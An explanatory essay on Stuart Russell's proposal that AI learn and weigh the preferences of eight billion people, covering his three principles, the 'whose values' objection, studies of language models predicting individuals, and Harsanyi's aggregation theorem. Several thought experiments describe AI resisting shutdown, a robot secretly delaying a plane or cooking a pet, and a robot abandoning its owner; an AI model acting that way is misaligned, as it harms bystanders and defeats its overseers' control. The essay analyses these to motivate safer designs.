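# Stuart Russell's proposal that AI learn the preferences of eight billion people

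## What did Russell propose, and how does it answer "Whose values?"

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed a way to build AI systems that would stay under human control however capable they became. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed goal. Russell wants them to build machines that serve people's preferences, start out not knowing what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

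The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Critics of the field often ask whose values the machine will have, since people disagree about what is good. Russell answers that the machine should predict what each person prefers, rather than be given any values, and should weigh people's preferences against one another when they conflict.

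### The objection and its source

Russell quotes the objection in three forms in chapter 7, on page 177. Two are general questions about whose values he is going to put in and who gets to decide what they are. The third challenges the right of "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" to settle the matter. It comes from Adam Elkus's article *How to Be Good: Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence* (Slate, 20 April 2016). In note 11 to the chapter, Russell dismisses the article as resting on "a misinterpretation of a journalist's brief interview" with him.

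Elkus's article starts from the expert systems of the 1980s, which engineers built by writing down a specialist's knowledge as rules. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1990 that every community has tacit knowledge that nobody can fully spell out for a computer, and that computers get their abilities from the social setting around them. In Elkus's example, a Japanese care robot behaves acceptably towards elderly Japanese people because its programmers understand Japanese society. Elkus concludes that machines will always reflect some particular community, which leaves the question of which people get to choose. Supporters of Donald Trump and of Bernie Sanders would choose differently. Elkus also doesn't trust the cultural record to teach machines values, since a machine could learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Elkus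 adds that Russell's talk of trade-offs assumes the machine should be a utilitarian, meaning roughly that it should add up benefits and harms across people and pick the best total.

Elkus's article partly misread Russell. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell floated an idea, beginning "You could say", that machines should do nothing where values conflict. Elkus cut the opening words and presented the idea as Russell's policy. But Elkus also cut the sentence "I think we will have to build in these value functions", which supports the article's reading better than anything it quoted. Russell went on to predict a "values industry". A reader in 2016 could reasonably think that he meant to install values, even though he also described machines learning them from behaviour, as Elkus acknowledged. Within the week, Ariel Conn of the Future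 of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, published a rebuttal. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) complained of inaccuracies but granted that Elkus had some of the concerns right.

Russell also quotes only the first half of Elkus's sentence. In the second half, Elkus asks whether everyone should have a say in how the machine makes its trade-offs.

### Three principles

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build a machine that optimizes, give it an objective, and let it run. That worked while machines were weak, because anyone who chose a bad objective could switch the machine off and try again. A very capable machine with a bad objective would resist being switched off, since it could not achieve the objective once it was off. The objective need not be sinister. Russell imagines a domestic robot looking after hungry children in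 a house with an empty refrigerator. The robot might cook the family cat, because it recognizes the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

In place of the standard model he sets out three principles on page 173. He addresses them to the people who design AI systems and does not intend them as laws for a machine to obey. In paraphrase:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
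2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate evidence of what they prefer.

Under the first principle, the machine gives no weight to its own survival, except where that is useful to someone. The third principle ties the word "preference" to something observable. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a person has a preference if it would make no difference to any choice they make or might make. People often choose badly, so inferring their preferences from their choices is a large problem of its own for the machine.

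The proposal's safety comes mostly from the second principle, which makes the machine uncertain about its objective. A machine has a reason to listen when people tell it to stop only if it is unsure of its objective, because otherwise nothing they say could change its estimate of what they want. Suppose a robot tidying a house finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the owner would be glad to see them gone, a gain of 10 on some scale, and a 30 percent chance that she treasures them, a loss of 20. Throwing them out at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a machine that simply averaged over the possibilities would go ahead. If it asks first and acts only on a yes, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Asking is therefore better as long as it takes little effort and the owner knows her own mind. The same reasoning gives the machine a reason to let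 people switch it off, since their reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something they do not want.

Uncertainty about the objective changes the machine's behaviour only if people can still give it more information. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell concedes that if no further evidence about the objective could ever arrive, a machine might as well pursue the average of the possible objectives, which is the standard model again.

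He still holds this view. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, he said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, according to the Ukrainian report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (InternetUA, 2026). People take the word to mean a machine that knows exactly what they want, and he thinks such a machine is unattainable.

### "Preferences" in place of "values"

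In the slides for a conference talk, Russell (2017) gave the same three principles with "human values" where the book has "human preferences". He explains the change on page 178. He had meant "value" in the technical sense used in economics and AI, where it is close to "utility", a number for how desirable an outcome is to someone, whether the outcome is a pizza or paradise. His critics took the word in its ordinary sense, in which values are what people draw on when they face a moral dilemma.

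Russell defines preferences broadly. If a person could watch two films, each showing in full a future life they might lead, they would prefer whichever life they would pick, taking into account everything they care about, however far ahead. Moral convictions therefore still count when Russell speaks of preferences instead of "values". The machine has to predict and weigh a devout person's wish that others keep a religious rule, and Russell says in chapter 9 that such wishes carry some weight but never infinite weight. Many believers would object that this misdescribes what they believe.

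Russell also rejects the idea that machines need ethics to settle moral dilemmas. He writes that dilemmas have good arguments on both sides and that machines could get most of them wrong without catastrophe for humanity. He allows one exception, in note 13 to the chapter, which concerns anti-natalists. They hold that having children is wrong because to live is to suffer and because people damage the Earth. If someone regards the existence of humanity as a moral dilemma, Russell supposes that he does want machines to resolve it "the right way". The exception is partly a joke, but it shows that he is not neutral on every question.

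### What he claimed, and where

Russell answers "Whose values?" directly on pages 177 and 178. He writes that putting values into machines is "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid", because getting them right is so hard and getting them wrong could be disastrous. Machines should instead learn to predict which life each person would prefer, and should treat their predictions as uncertain and incomplete. He adds that a machine can, in principle, learn billions of these preference models, one for each person, and points out that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles. That comparison shows little more than that a company can store records on billions of people, since a social media profile is very different from a prediction of which life someone would choose.

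Later, in chapter 9 (p. 212), Russell writes that a machine "could learn eight billion preference models", again "in principle". He thinks the task is less hopeless in practice than it sounds, because machines can share what they learn and people's preferences have a lot in common.

Both passages are about what is feasible. The common paraphrase, that AI *must* learn the preferences of all eight billion people, is stronger than either. On page 173, Russell does ask that the machine try to understand and satisfy, as far as possible, "the preferences of each person". A machine could make a fair attempt at that for the people its actions affect without holding a separate model of everyone alive.

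### Predicting a preference without adopting it

Russell argues that a machine can learn people's values without adopting them, and the rest of his answer to "Whose values?" depends on this. People who ask the question assume that the machine will end up holding the values it learns. He writes on page 212 that a robot in a vegetarian household only has to learn what vegetarians like to eat, and then it will not cook meat for them. It does not have to become a vegetarian itself, although people expect it to. If the meat-eating neighbours borrow it for a dinner party with its owner's permission, it will cook meat for them. A restaurant chef similarly learns to make dishes for customers with different tastes.

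On page 179, he extends the point to bad conduct with the example of an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children to attend university. A machine that watches him does not learn to take bribes, just as criminologists do not become criminals. It learns that he badly wants his children to be educated, and it looks for ways to help him without making other people worse off. This is also the closest Russell comes in the book to answering Elkus's worry about *The Birth of a Nation*. He expects machines to learn from books and films, but sees no reason for them to take the contents at face value.

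The distinction is sound, and it shows that a machine serving people with different values doesn't need one correct set of its own. But the kitchen examples are easy, since each household gets its own dinner and the chef can cook two dishes. Two pages later, Russell gives a harder case, a robot that manages the atmosphere. If many people want the sky to be a different colour, the robot has to look for a compromise, perhaps an orange sky on the third Friday of each month. Even a perfect prediction of what everyone wants would not settle what the robot should do. The same is true of the bribery example, where someone has to decide how much weight to give the official's family relative to everyone else.

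Russell says the robot has one preference of its own, which is to help people achieve theirs. That preference is a value in the everyday sense of the word, and the robot's designers put it there.

### The exchange with Gardels

Five years after the book, Russell made the argument again in response to Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, published in the magazine on 26 April 2024, Gardels argued that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples, and contrasted the individualism of Silicon Valley with a Chinese tradition that sees each person as embedded in a community. Russell wrote in to object, and Gardels printed the reply soon afterwards in *Human-Compatible AI*.

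Russell wrote that nobody he knew of in the field believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to be put into the machine. Some people outside his circle come fairly close to that view. In an interview with Shao (2026), *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt says he wants developers to encode sets of values in AI systems. He would not impose one ethical tradition on the world, but he thinks different societies share enough to supply a common set.

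Russell's more interesting reply was that diversity is "far from impossible to handle". Suppose a simple machine maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. Its choice will reflect the supposedly communitarian values of Chinese people if its action affects only them, and the supposed individualism of Americans if it affects only Americans. The arithmetic supports his claim. If uᵢ(a) is the utility of action a to person i, the machine picks the action with the largest total, W(a) = Σ uᵢ(a). When the available actions make no difference to Americans, their part of the sum is the same whatever the machine does, so only the Chinese part can affect the choice.

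This result has two limits. First, few actions affect only one group. Preferences in Russell's sense cover everything a person cares about, and many Americans care about what happens in China, so their part of the sum may change after all. Second, the machine applies the same rule to everybody, which is to add up individual utilities. If a community's members think that elders or a religious authority should decide, the machine will count those members' wishes but won't adopt their way of deciding. Russell argues the separate question of whether summing is the right rule at length elsewhere in the book.

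When an action affects both groups and they want different things, Russell says there will have to be trade-offs, and it makes no difference whether an AI system, the UN, Microsoft or God does the choosing. He is right that trade-offs are unavoidable in such conflicts, since no decision-maker can give everyone everything. But someone who asks "Whose values?" may care a great deal whether the UN or Microsoft decides.

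### Which values are correct, and who may decide

The objection therefore contains two questions, and Russell lists both on page 177. "Whose values are you going to put in?" asks which content is right, while "Who gets to decide what the values are?" asks about authority. He treats them as a single misunderstanding. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, groups both questions under the normative side of alignment, as opposed to the technical side. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov come closer to separating them in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025). They ask whether there is good reason to think a morally controversial output is correct and whether it has political legitimacy, and they find that the leading alignment methods fall short on both.

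A panel of experts might find the correct answer and still have no right to impose it. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine what could be wrong with leaving alignment to those who know most. They think the most promising objection is that some people would illegitimately coerce others through the AI, but they do not treat it as proven. The objection holds only if, among other things, the way an AI is aligned can coerce its users at all and a democratic procedure would fix the problem.

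Russell answers the question about content directly. The designers do not have to decide whether vegetarians or meat-eaters are right, or individualists or communitarians, because the machine predicts what each of them wants without favoring any of these views.

Russell's answer leaves several decisions for someone to make. His first principle covers only human preferences, a choice he defends on page 174, so animals count only as far as people care about them. On the same page he adopts equal treatment of everyone "for the time being" and leaves open how to count people not yet born. He suggests on page 179 that machines may have to treat people differently if they want others to suffer, so someone must decide who those people are. On page 213 he imagines domestic robots arriving with broad initial expectations about their owners, "perhaps tailored for the US market", and presumably the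 manufacturer does the tailoring.

Russell does not claim to have settled these matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he lists as an open research problem what rule a machine should use to decide when its actions affect more than one person. He does not name a person, body or procedure that should choose that rule, either in his reply in chapter 7 or in his letter to Gardels.

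## Can a machine learn what each person prefers?

A machine could not learn the preferences of eight billion people if it had to study each one from scratch. Russell answers that machines can share what they learn and that people have much in common. He adds on page 213 of *Human Compatible* that a person's group membership gives the machine a first guess, which it then corrects using the person's behaviour.

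### Starting from a shared guess

Russell gives the example of a domestic robot designed for the US market. In Berkeley, California, such robots encounter members of the local Green Party, who are much more likely than the average American to be vegetarian, to compost and to take public transportation. A new robot in a Green household can then start from what other robots have learned about Greens.

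Russell gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that 5 percent of Americans and 30 percent of Berkeley Greens are vegetarian. A vegetarian comes home from a shopping trip without meat with probability 0.95, and anyone else with probability 0.3. The robot sees one trip without meat. If its starting guess was p, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

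P(vegetarian | no meat) = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.3(1 − p)).

The robot reaches 0.0475 / 0.3325, or about 14 percent, from a starting guess of 5 percent. It reaches 0.285 / 0.495, or about 58 percent, from the group-based guess of 30 percent. A robot that started at 5 percent would need three meatless trips to pass 58 percent, assuming the trips are independent. Knowing about Greens therefore saves about two shopping trips, which hardly matters for diet. Such knowledge would matter much more for preferences that people rarely reveal, such as how they would want doctors to treat them if they were dying.

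The guess is also easy to correct. If the Green shopper comes home with meat, the robot's estimate drops from 30 percent to 3 percent. Russell allows for Greens who eat whale meat and drive monster trucks. But the robot can correct its guess only after it sees the relevant behaviour, and until then it will treat an unusual Green as a typical one.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

To use Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability that a person with given preferences will act in a given way. This is hard to estimate because people often act against their own preferences. Russell's example on page 232 is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. He wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead, so it would be wrong to infer from those moves that he wanted to lose. Russell concludes that a machine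 has to understand something about how people think before it can learn what they want.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI researchers usually assume people are "noisily rational". In the standard version, the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility to that person and β measures how reliably they choose well. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. A person with β = 0 chooses at random.

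Random mistakes average out as a machine observes more choices, but real mistakes often go the same way each time. If someone gives in to the same temptation every evening and regrets it every morning, a machine that assumes mistakes are random will infer a strong preference for giving in.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a person's behaviour is not enough to determine what the person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Many different pairs of p and R would fit that behaviour equally well, even if the machine had a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation.

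In one pair for Lee's match, he wanted to win and sometimes miscalculated. In another, he wanted to play exactly the moves he played, and chose them perfectly. In a third, he wanted to lose but was so bad at it that he kept playing strong moves. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists normally do, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that absurd explanations like the second are simpler than the sensible first one, and that the third is about as simple as the first. Their result is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends partly on the programming language used to describe an explanation.

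They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about human rationality, which no amount of observation can supply. The task is not hopeless, because people share many of these assumptions. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that Lee wanted to win. Russell also accepts that observation is not enough, since he writes that humans learn one another's values with a little guidance from biology. But the designers then have to give the machine some view of which choices are mistakes, and people do not always agree about that.

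An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which Russell describes on pages 238 and 239, shows how hard it can be to determine what a person prefers. Subjects held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15 degrees. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman thought they remembered the worst moment and the end, and mostly ignored the duration. He called the choice a mistake, but he also wrote that a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want. A machine choosing for these subjects would have to decide whether to minimize their discomfort or follow their choice, and it could not learn which is right by watching more subjects.

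A machine can still predict behaviour. A program could predict Lee's losing move perfectly without knowing which of the three explanations is true. It needs to know that only when it has to decide whether to warn him.

### Changing and missing preferences

Russell distinguishes between learning what one prefers and having one's preferences change. He had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, so he did not know whether he would like it. He would learn something about himself by trying it, but not by taking a drug that changed his preferences.

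When a person's preferences change, a machine has to choose between what they wanted before and what they want now. People who become seriously ill, for example, often change their views about treatment and end-of-life care dramatically. In the legend, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he says once he hears the Sirens. Following his earlier wishes seems obviously right, but it seems much less right to hold a patient to a refusal of treatment that she made when she was healthy.

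A machine could also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell thinks social media algorithms have already done this to get more clicks. Having a useful robot around will change what people want whatever the robot does, so forbidding machines to influence preferences would not work. He suggests on page 243 that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which processes of change are acceptable. Many people would be glad to have their views changed by travel, or by serious discussion of many moral traditions, without knowing where it would lead them. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral" and admits that some people will strongly disagree.

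They would have a point, since parents who want their children to keep the family's religion may not see several months in another culture as neutral. Meta-preferences are also preferences, so the machine has to infer them from the same imperfect behaviour, and experience can change them too. Asking people about them is still better than letting a machine reshape its users unchecked, but it doesn't solve the original problem.

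Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people always have a preference between two outcomes. If every outcome has a utility, then for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. Russell imagines a school-leaver, Alice, who cannot say whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. If the two careers were exactly equal for her, an extra $100 a year for mining should make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't.

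Russell attributes Alice's hesitation to uncertainty about the jobs, the future of the mine and her own feelings about coal dust. He thinks that if she could watch a full film of each life, a clear preference would often emerge, and "there is an answer to the actual question". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and that some values have no common measure. If they are right, watching the films might create Alice's preference instead of revealing it. They add that a person's preferences can conflict from one context to another, so it is unclear what a machine should match. They suggest describing such preferences with ranges or several numbers, and designing assistants around the ideal of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences.

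When one of Alice's preferences is missing, a machine that serves only her can leave the decision to her. A machine that adds up utilities across people has more difficulty, because it has no single number to add for Alice.

### How well can machines predict individuals?

Researchers can now test part of Russell's claim with large language models. They give a model information about a real person, ask it to answer questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

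The best-known attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the measures two weeks later. In 2024 the team reported that its simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The revised version of the paper uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives these results for the same survey:

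| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, after training on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The researchers withheld each person's answers to the test questions. Using interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between giving everyone the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. The 75.2 percent came from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. With the same training but only demographic details about each person, it reached 62.2 percent. This gives some support to Russell's idea of shared learning, as long as the machine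 also has a good deal of information about the individual. It may not need a two-hour interview, since removing 80 percent of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

The simulations were worse at predicting people's choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, those that used interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Using only demographic details gave an error of 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28, so what people said about themselves did not help predict their choices in the games.

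Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and compared the twins with 1,784 people across 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, but random answers scored 0.629, and twins given only demographic details scored 0.746. For each outcome, the team also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too, and the correlation averaged only 0.20.

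*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that, on personality questionnaires, models with low average error often give answers close to those people in general would give.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a model can be fairly accurate while capturing little about the individual. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. One person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and a personal preference model has to capture those deviations. In a dataset where 2,058 people had answered some questions twice, about 61 percent of the variation in deviations was stable, so a model could have predicted much of it. The language model explained about 5 percent of the variation in deviations. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was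 more accurate than using the language model.

Ahn and colleagues also tried a simple statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It explained about 15 percent of the variation using the same personal records. The records therefore held information that the language model was not using, and other people's answers helped to extract it. But in both cases where the researchers could compare a language model before and after training on human answers, the trained version captured less of what was distinctive about people's answers to particular questions.

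Some results are good and others poor partly because the questions differed. Park and colleagues did well on politics, religion and family, which come up naturally in an interview about someone's life. Ahn and colleagues found that the language model did far better on the policies people support than on other questions, where its predictions captured almost nothing specific to each person. The poor results also come mostly from models older than Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better. On the economic games, however, the interviews did not improve Opus 5.5's predictions.

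Other researchers have tried to personalize reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies and which companies train on people's choices between pairs of replies. A standard reward model gives everyone the same scores. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, added a personal part for each user u:

score for u = shared score + personal adjustment for u.

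The researchers fitted this model to two large collections of real choices, PRISM and Community Alignment. For 200 Community Alignment users, who had made a median of 225 choices each, removing the personal adjustment changed accuracy on new choices by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, an adjustment based on only five choices made predictions slightly worse. The method did work when the researchers planted strong artificial preferences in the PRISM data, raising accuracy from 54 to 83 percent. They don't rule out that real users have weaker preferences, or preferences that this kind of model cannot represent.

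They also found a fault in the released code for an earlier method, LoRe. The code stored the rejected replies with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred reply by its formatting. When they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 percent to 59 percent.

For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of good replies, one that met a particular user's criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model picked the reply that met the criteria at most 75.94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It had no information about the user, so its score mostly reflects what people in general want from a reply. Models designed for personalization scored lower, between 49 and 68 percent, although Ma and colleagues had to adapt some of them to a dataset with only one question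 per user.

These experiments all measure survey answers, choices in small games or judgements of chatbot replies. The preferences Russell wants AI to learn are about whole future lives, and he warns on page 236 against identifying them with simple choices between options that people cannot fully evaluate. Nobody can show a person films of two possible futures and ask which they prefer, so a model of these preferences cannot be checked directly. People's consistency over two weeks is a poor substitute, because people can be consistently wrong about what they would like. Someone might refuse durian all their life, then eat a piece in a fruit salad and find it delicious.

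Russell's proposal allows for some poor predictions, because the machine is supposed to treat its models of people's preferences as uncertain and to ask before doing anything important. But if it is confident that everyone wants what the average person wants, it will not ask the people who differ.

### What today's assistants do

AI companies write down how their assistants should behave and let each user adjust that behaviour within limits, rather than waiting for accurate models of people's preferences.

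Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on what Claude should be like, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. Many people inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. It covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and some of the company's specialized models do not fully fit it.

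OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions do not cover. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation, and it is fairly close to Russell's principle that a machine should serve human preferences. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar.

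Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what remains, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a person intends and prefers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. The company admits that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

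Under these rules, a user who likes short, blunt answers can get them, and the model may remember the preference next time. A user who wants help with something dangerous should not get it, even if the model interprets the request correctly. Russell's machine would probably refuse too, but because of the harm to other people. OpenAI's model is supposed to refuse because the company has set a limit in advance, which is much closer to putting values into the machine than Russell wanted.

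## Why add up everyone's preferences, and does the argument hold?

A machine that could predict everyone's preferences would still need a rule for choosing between them. In chapter 9 of *Human Compatible*, Russell starts with the simplest rule he can think of, in which each machine serves only its owner. He rejects it and moves to one that counts everyone's preferences equally.

### The loyal robot and the impartial robot

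In Russell's example, Harriet owns a robot called Robbie. She is due to meet the secretary-general at 7:30 and has forgotten that her twentieth anniversary dinner is at 7:00. Robbie solves her problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane with "some kind of computer malfunction" (p. 215).

If Harriet cared about other people, Robbie would not do this, because her preferences would include theirs. If she is indifferent to them, one proposed remedy is strict liability, which would make Harriet or the manufacturer pay for whatever harm Robbie does, as most US states make an owner pay when a dog bites a child. Russell thinks Robbie would then delay planes in ways that nobody could detect. Robbie could also do a lot of harm legally, such as cutting in line at the supermarket or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. Russell imagines societies passing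 hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they understand the moral principle behind the law or because they aren't clever enough to find them.

Russell may be too quick to dismiss the law, since investigators could inspect a robot's records in a way they cannot inspect a person's memory. But that would help only if they could understand the records, and they might not be able to if the machine were more capable than people, which is the case Russell worries about.

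The opposite rule is to maximize the sum of everyone's utilities, with each person counting equally. Russell argues that people build machines to bring about consequences and should therefore judge them by their consequences. He also thinks impartiality suits machines better than humans. A person's rights can conflict with a duty to help others, but a robot has no rights, so people can require it to sacrifice itself to save a life.

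Critics of utilitarianism often say that it would approve of killing one person for organs that could save five. Russell replies that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. This reply works only if people find out about the killings, and he has just argued that capable machines can hide what they do. He could give a better reply, because his machine counts preferences as well as feelings. Most people would strongly prefer not to live in a world where machines secretly kill patients, even if they never found out.

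The impartial robot also has a commercial problem, which Russell calls the Somalia problem (pp. 226–227). Harriet comes home hungry after working through lunch and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and so it would never help anyone.

Russell offers some tentative remedies. Robbie could have some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on what she paid. Society could compensate her when it needs Robbie elsewhere. Robots could coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once, and Robbie might not have to go. Or new kinds of economic relationship might emerge. If dinner is worth 1 unit to Harriet and Robbie's help is worth 50 to someone in Somalia, extra loyalty keeps Robbie at home only if Harriet's preferences count more than 50 times as much as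 the other person's. Tying loyalty to what owners pay would also give rich people more weight than poor people. Compensation avoids this, but someone has to fund it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Russell's main argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi, a Nobel laureate and his late colleague at Berkeley. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, set out what became known as the social aggregation theorem. It applies to anyone who makes decisions for a fixed group of people. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a modern version in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), with three conditions:

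1. Each member's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Roughly, members can rank all the options, including gambles, and they choose as if they gave each outcome a number and picked the option with the highest average.
2. The decision-maker's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If every member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the decision-maker agrees. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the decision-maker.

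Economists call the third condition the Pareto principle. Given all three, the decision-maker must maximize

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + ... + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ is a positive weight. Russell's version asks only that the decision-maker be indifferent whenever everyone else is. That gives a weighted sum too, but some weights could be zero or negative. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that ruling this out takes a further condition.

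An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose a machine is designed to favor equality, so it adds up the square roots of people's utilities. It can give Alice and Bob 4 units of utility each, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected 5 units. But the machine scores the equal split at √4 + √4 = 4 and the coin toss at √10, or about 3.2, so it chooses the equal split. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about one proposal for a benevolent AI, argues that anyone who adds a term for equality risks building an AI that makes a choice humanity unanimously rejects.

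Someone who cares about fairness could give up the second condition instead. Suppose a machine has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients. Many people think it should toss a coin. A machine that maximizes a weighted sum can never strictly prefer the toss, because the toss's score is the average of the two outcomes' scores, which cannot exceed the higher one. Greaves lists the economist Peter Diamond among those who doubt that the axioms should apply to a decision-maker acting for a group. Russell's approach partly answers this objection, because people's dislike of inequality is itself a preference that the machine can count, though only to the extent that people care about it.

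Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later authors proved the result correctly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a decision-maker violates the Pareto principle only slightly, its rule is still close to a weighted sum. The first condition is harder to defend than the mathematics, because real people may have no preference at all between some options, like Russell's Alice with her two careers. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes a later result that reaches a utilitarian conclusion without any of the expected utility axioms.

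The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. A machine that gave Alice a weight of 1,000 and Bob a weight of 1 would satisfy every condition. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by asking what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Their expected utility would be the average, (U₁ + ... + Uₙ)/n, so they would give everyone the same weight. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position.

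Harsanyi's argument also requires the chooser to compare being Alice with being Bob, which means putting their utilities on one scale. The theorem doesn't provide that scale. If all of Alice's utilities are multiplied by ten, they still describe the same preferences, and if her weight is also cut to a tenth, the decisions stay the same. Giving everyone equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units for each person's utility.

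### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem come from people's choices between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, and the two may differ. Weymark set out his version of the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

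Suppose Alice can live in a single room, a flat or a house. She would choose the flat over a gamble between the house and the room unless the chance of the house was at least 80 percent. If the room has utility 0 and the house 1, the flat has utility 0.8. But perhaps she just dislikes gambling, and moving from the room to the flat would give her only half the welfare gain of moving to the house. Moving her from the flat to the house would then add 0.2 to her utility but 0.5 to her welfare. If the money for that move could instead give Bob 0.3 on either measure, spending it on Bob would add more to total utility, but spending it on Alice would add more to total welfare.

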